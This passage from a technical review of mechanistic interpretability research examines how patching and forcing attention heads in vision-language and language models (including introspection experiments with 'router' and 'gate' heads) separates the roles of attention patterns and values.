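The evidence about attention is only observational. Lietzow and colleagues recorded how much of each selected head's attention went to the image under each question. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share was 0.19 to 0.24 higher on average when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, it was between 0.5 and 0.9 under both questions and barely changed. They conclude that heads in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT redirect attention between image and text, whereas PaliGemma's heads read different content from the same places.

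Both conclusions are plausible, but neither follows from the interventions. A head in PaliGemma could move its attention from the strawberry to the background without changing the total attention it gives the image. A head in Qwen-VL could shift a fifth of its attention between image and text and still write nearly the same output, if what it reads from each has similar effects on the answer.

The claim about PaliGemma also depends on how the model processes the image. If the image tokens come first and can't attend to the question, a head can copy different information from them only by changing its attention weights, as with the names in Nanda's prompts. The new content would then have to come from the text tokens. Patching the attention patterns and the values separately in all five models would test the whole account.

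Such a test would need to cover different numbers of heads in different models. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing the whole group changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those, removing any single head was not enough to change the answer. In the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, removing one head changed 58.7% of the answers about usual colour. Patching one pattern at a time would therefore make attention look less important in Qwen-VL, even if it accounted for the same share of the effect in both models.

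Lietzow and colleagues also repeated the search with the question fixed and the picture changed from the ordinary colour to the wrong one. They had already found 61% of the heads this selected. Changing the colour does not move the strawberry, so these heads could respond through their values without attending anywhere new. The researchers measured attention only for the change of question, and the split between attention and values in the same heads might be different when the picture changes.

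### Different parts at successive steps

Gandikota and colleagues did patch the parts separately, in a more recent Qwen model and on the task of finding a letter inside a shape. They used 200 pairs of prompts to choose the heads and another 100 to choose the number of heads. Their results come from 500 held-out pairs.

Different parts of the attention computation carry the information at different points in the prompt. At the word that names the shape, patching queries and image keys shifted the answer, while patching image values barely did. At the colon, where the model answers, patching only the values that the relay heads read was enough to shift it.

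The relay heads attend to the shape word in both prompts, but the location stored there differs. In another test, Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the text, and the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. The heads therefore need to attend to the text. As in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, blocking attention shows which tokens the heads depend on, but it doesn't show what carries the difference between two prompts.

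The effect of a patch also depends on the layer. When the researchers patched the whole residual stream at the colon, the model kept its original answer at least 99.6% of the time up to layer 20. In layers 23 to 29, it gave the letter at the donor's location in the recipient's image. From layer 30, it gave the donor's own letter in at least 95% of cases. A patch from layer 30 onward transfers an answer the model has already computed, so it can't show whether the model needed attention to find that answer.

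Model size seems to matter less within the Qwen3-VL family. Gandikota and colleagues found the same kinds of heads in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the same heads located the correct panel when the question named a colour instead of a shape.

### Forcing heads to read another position

Researchers can also set a head's attention by hand, without a donor run. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* while studying whether models can report changes to their own activations. Their prompts list ten labelled words. The text is the same in every run, but in some runs they add a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at one of the words. The model has to give that word's label, or answer "none" if no vector was added.

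Cheng and colleagues added the refusal vectors at every position, so much of the vectors' effect on the attention scores cancelled in the softmax. A vector added at a single position can change some keys and not others, which can make a head attend more to that position.

Zou and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs at the last token affect which position the model reports. They found two in Qwen3-4B, one in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Gemma-3-12B. They call these router heads and compare them to heads that Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, which copy an answer option and whose attention persuasive text redirects. In example prompts, adding the vector increased the router heads' attention to the token just after the altered word.

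To test the role of this attention, they added the vector at one word but made the router heads attend only to the token after a different word, without editing the values. The table averages six sets of labels, each with 270,000 trials. The last row comes from runs with the vector and normal attention.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the forced position | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
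| Reported the altered position | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |
| Reported another position | 2.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| Answered "none" | 32.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |
| Reported the altered position, normal attention | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |

Excluding "none" answers, the answer matched the forced position 94% of the time in Qwen, 85% in Llama and 52% in Gemma. Where these heads attend can therefore determine the answer, at least in Qwen and Llama. The difference between those two models may not mean much, because the reported intervals for the first row overlap (55% to 70% for Qwen and 68% to 72% for Llama).

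The models often reported the forced position, even though it is next to a word that received no vector. In half of the pairs, it also comes earlier in the prompt than the altered word, so the vector can't have affected it. The token after each word must therefore already hold content that identifies its position, which the router heads pass on through their values when they read that token.

The result does not measure how much attention contributed in the ordinary run, where the router heads divide their attention among many tokens and the vector shifts only some of it. The forced pattern puts a weight of 1 on a single token, which may never happen in normal use. Qwen and Llama even output the forced position more often than they output the altered one with normal attention, so the intervention can have a stronger effect than the process it is meant to explain.

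Measuring the router heads' ordinary contribution would require replaying their patterns and freezing them. If the model still reported the right position with those patterns frozen, the information must also have reached the answer through values or other heads. Zou and colleagues ran neither experiment. They also do not report forcing other heads in the same layers to read a different position, which would show how specific the effect is to the router heads.

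Controlling two heads isn't enough in Gemma, possibly because other heads also pass on the position. With ordered digits as labels, Gemma's answer matched the altered position in 46.7% of trials and the forced position in only 35.5%. The altered position was also the more frequent answer when the labels were ordered number words.

Zou and colleagues also identified a larger group of earlier heads, the gate heads, which affect whether the model reports any position. For these they compared the two parts directly, by splitting the change in a head's output into two terms (leaving out $W_O$, as before):

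$$\sum_j A^1_j\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\, v^0_j$$

The first term applies the new attention weights to the changes in the values, and the second applies the changes in the attention weights to the old values. In all three models, removing the first term lowered accuracy more than removing the second. But the first term also includes the whole interaction between the two changes, so this comparison favours the values. Removing the interaction separately would show how much of the difference comes from including it in the first term.
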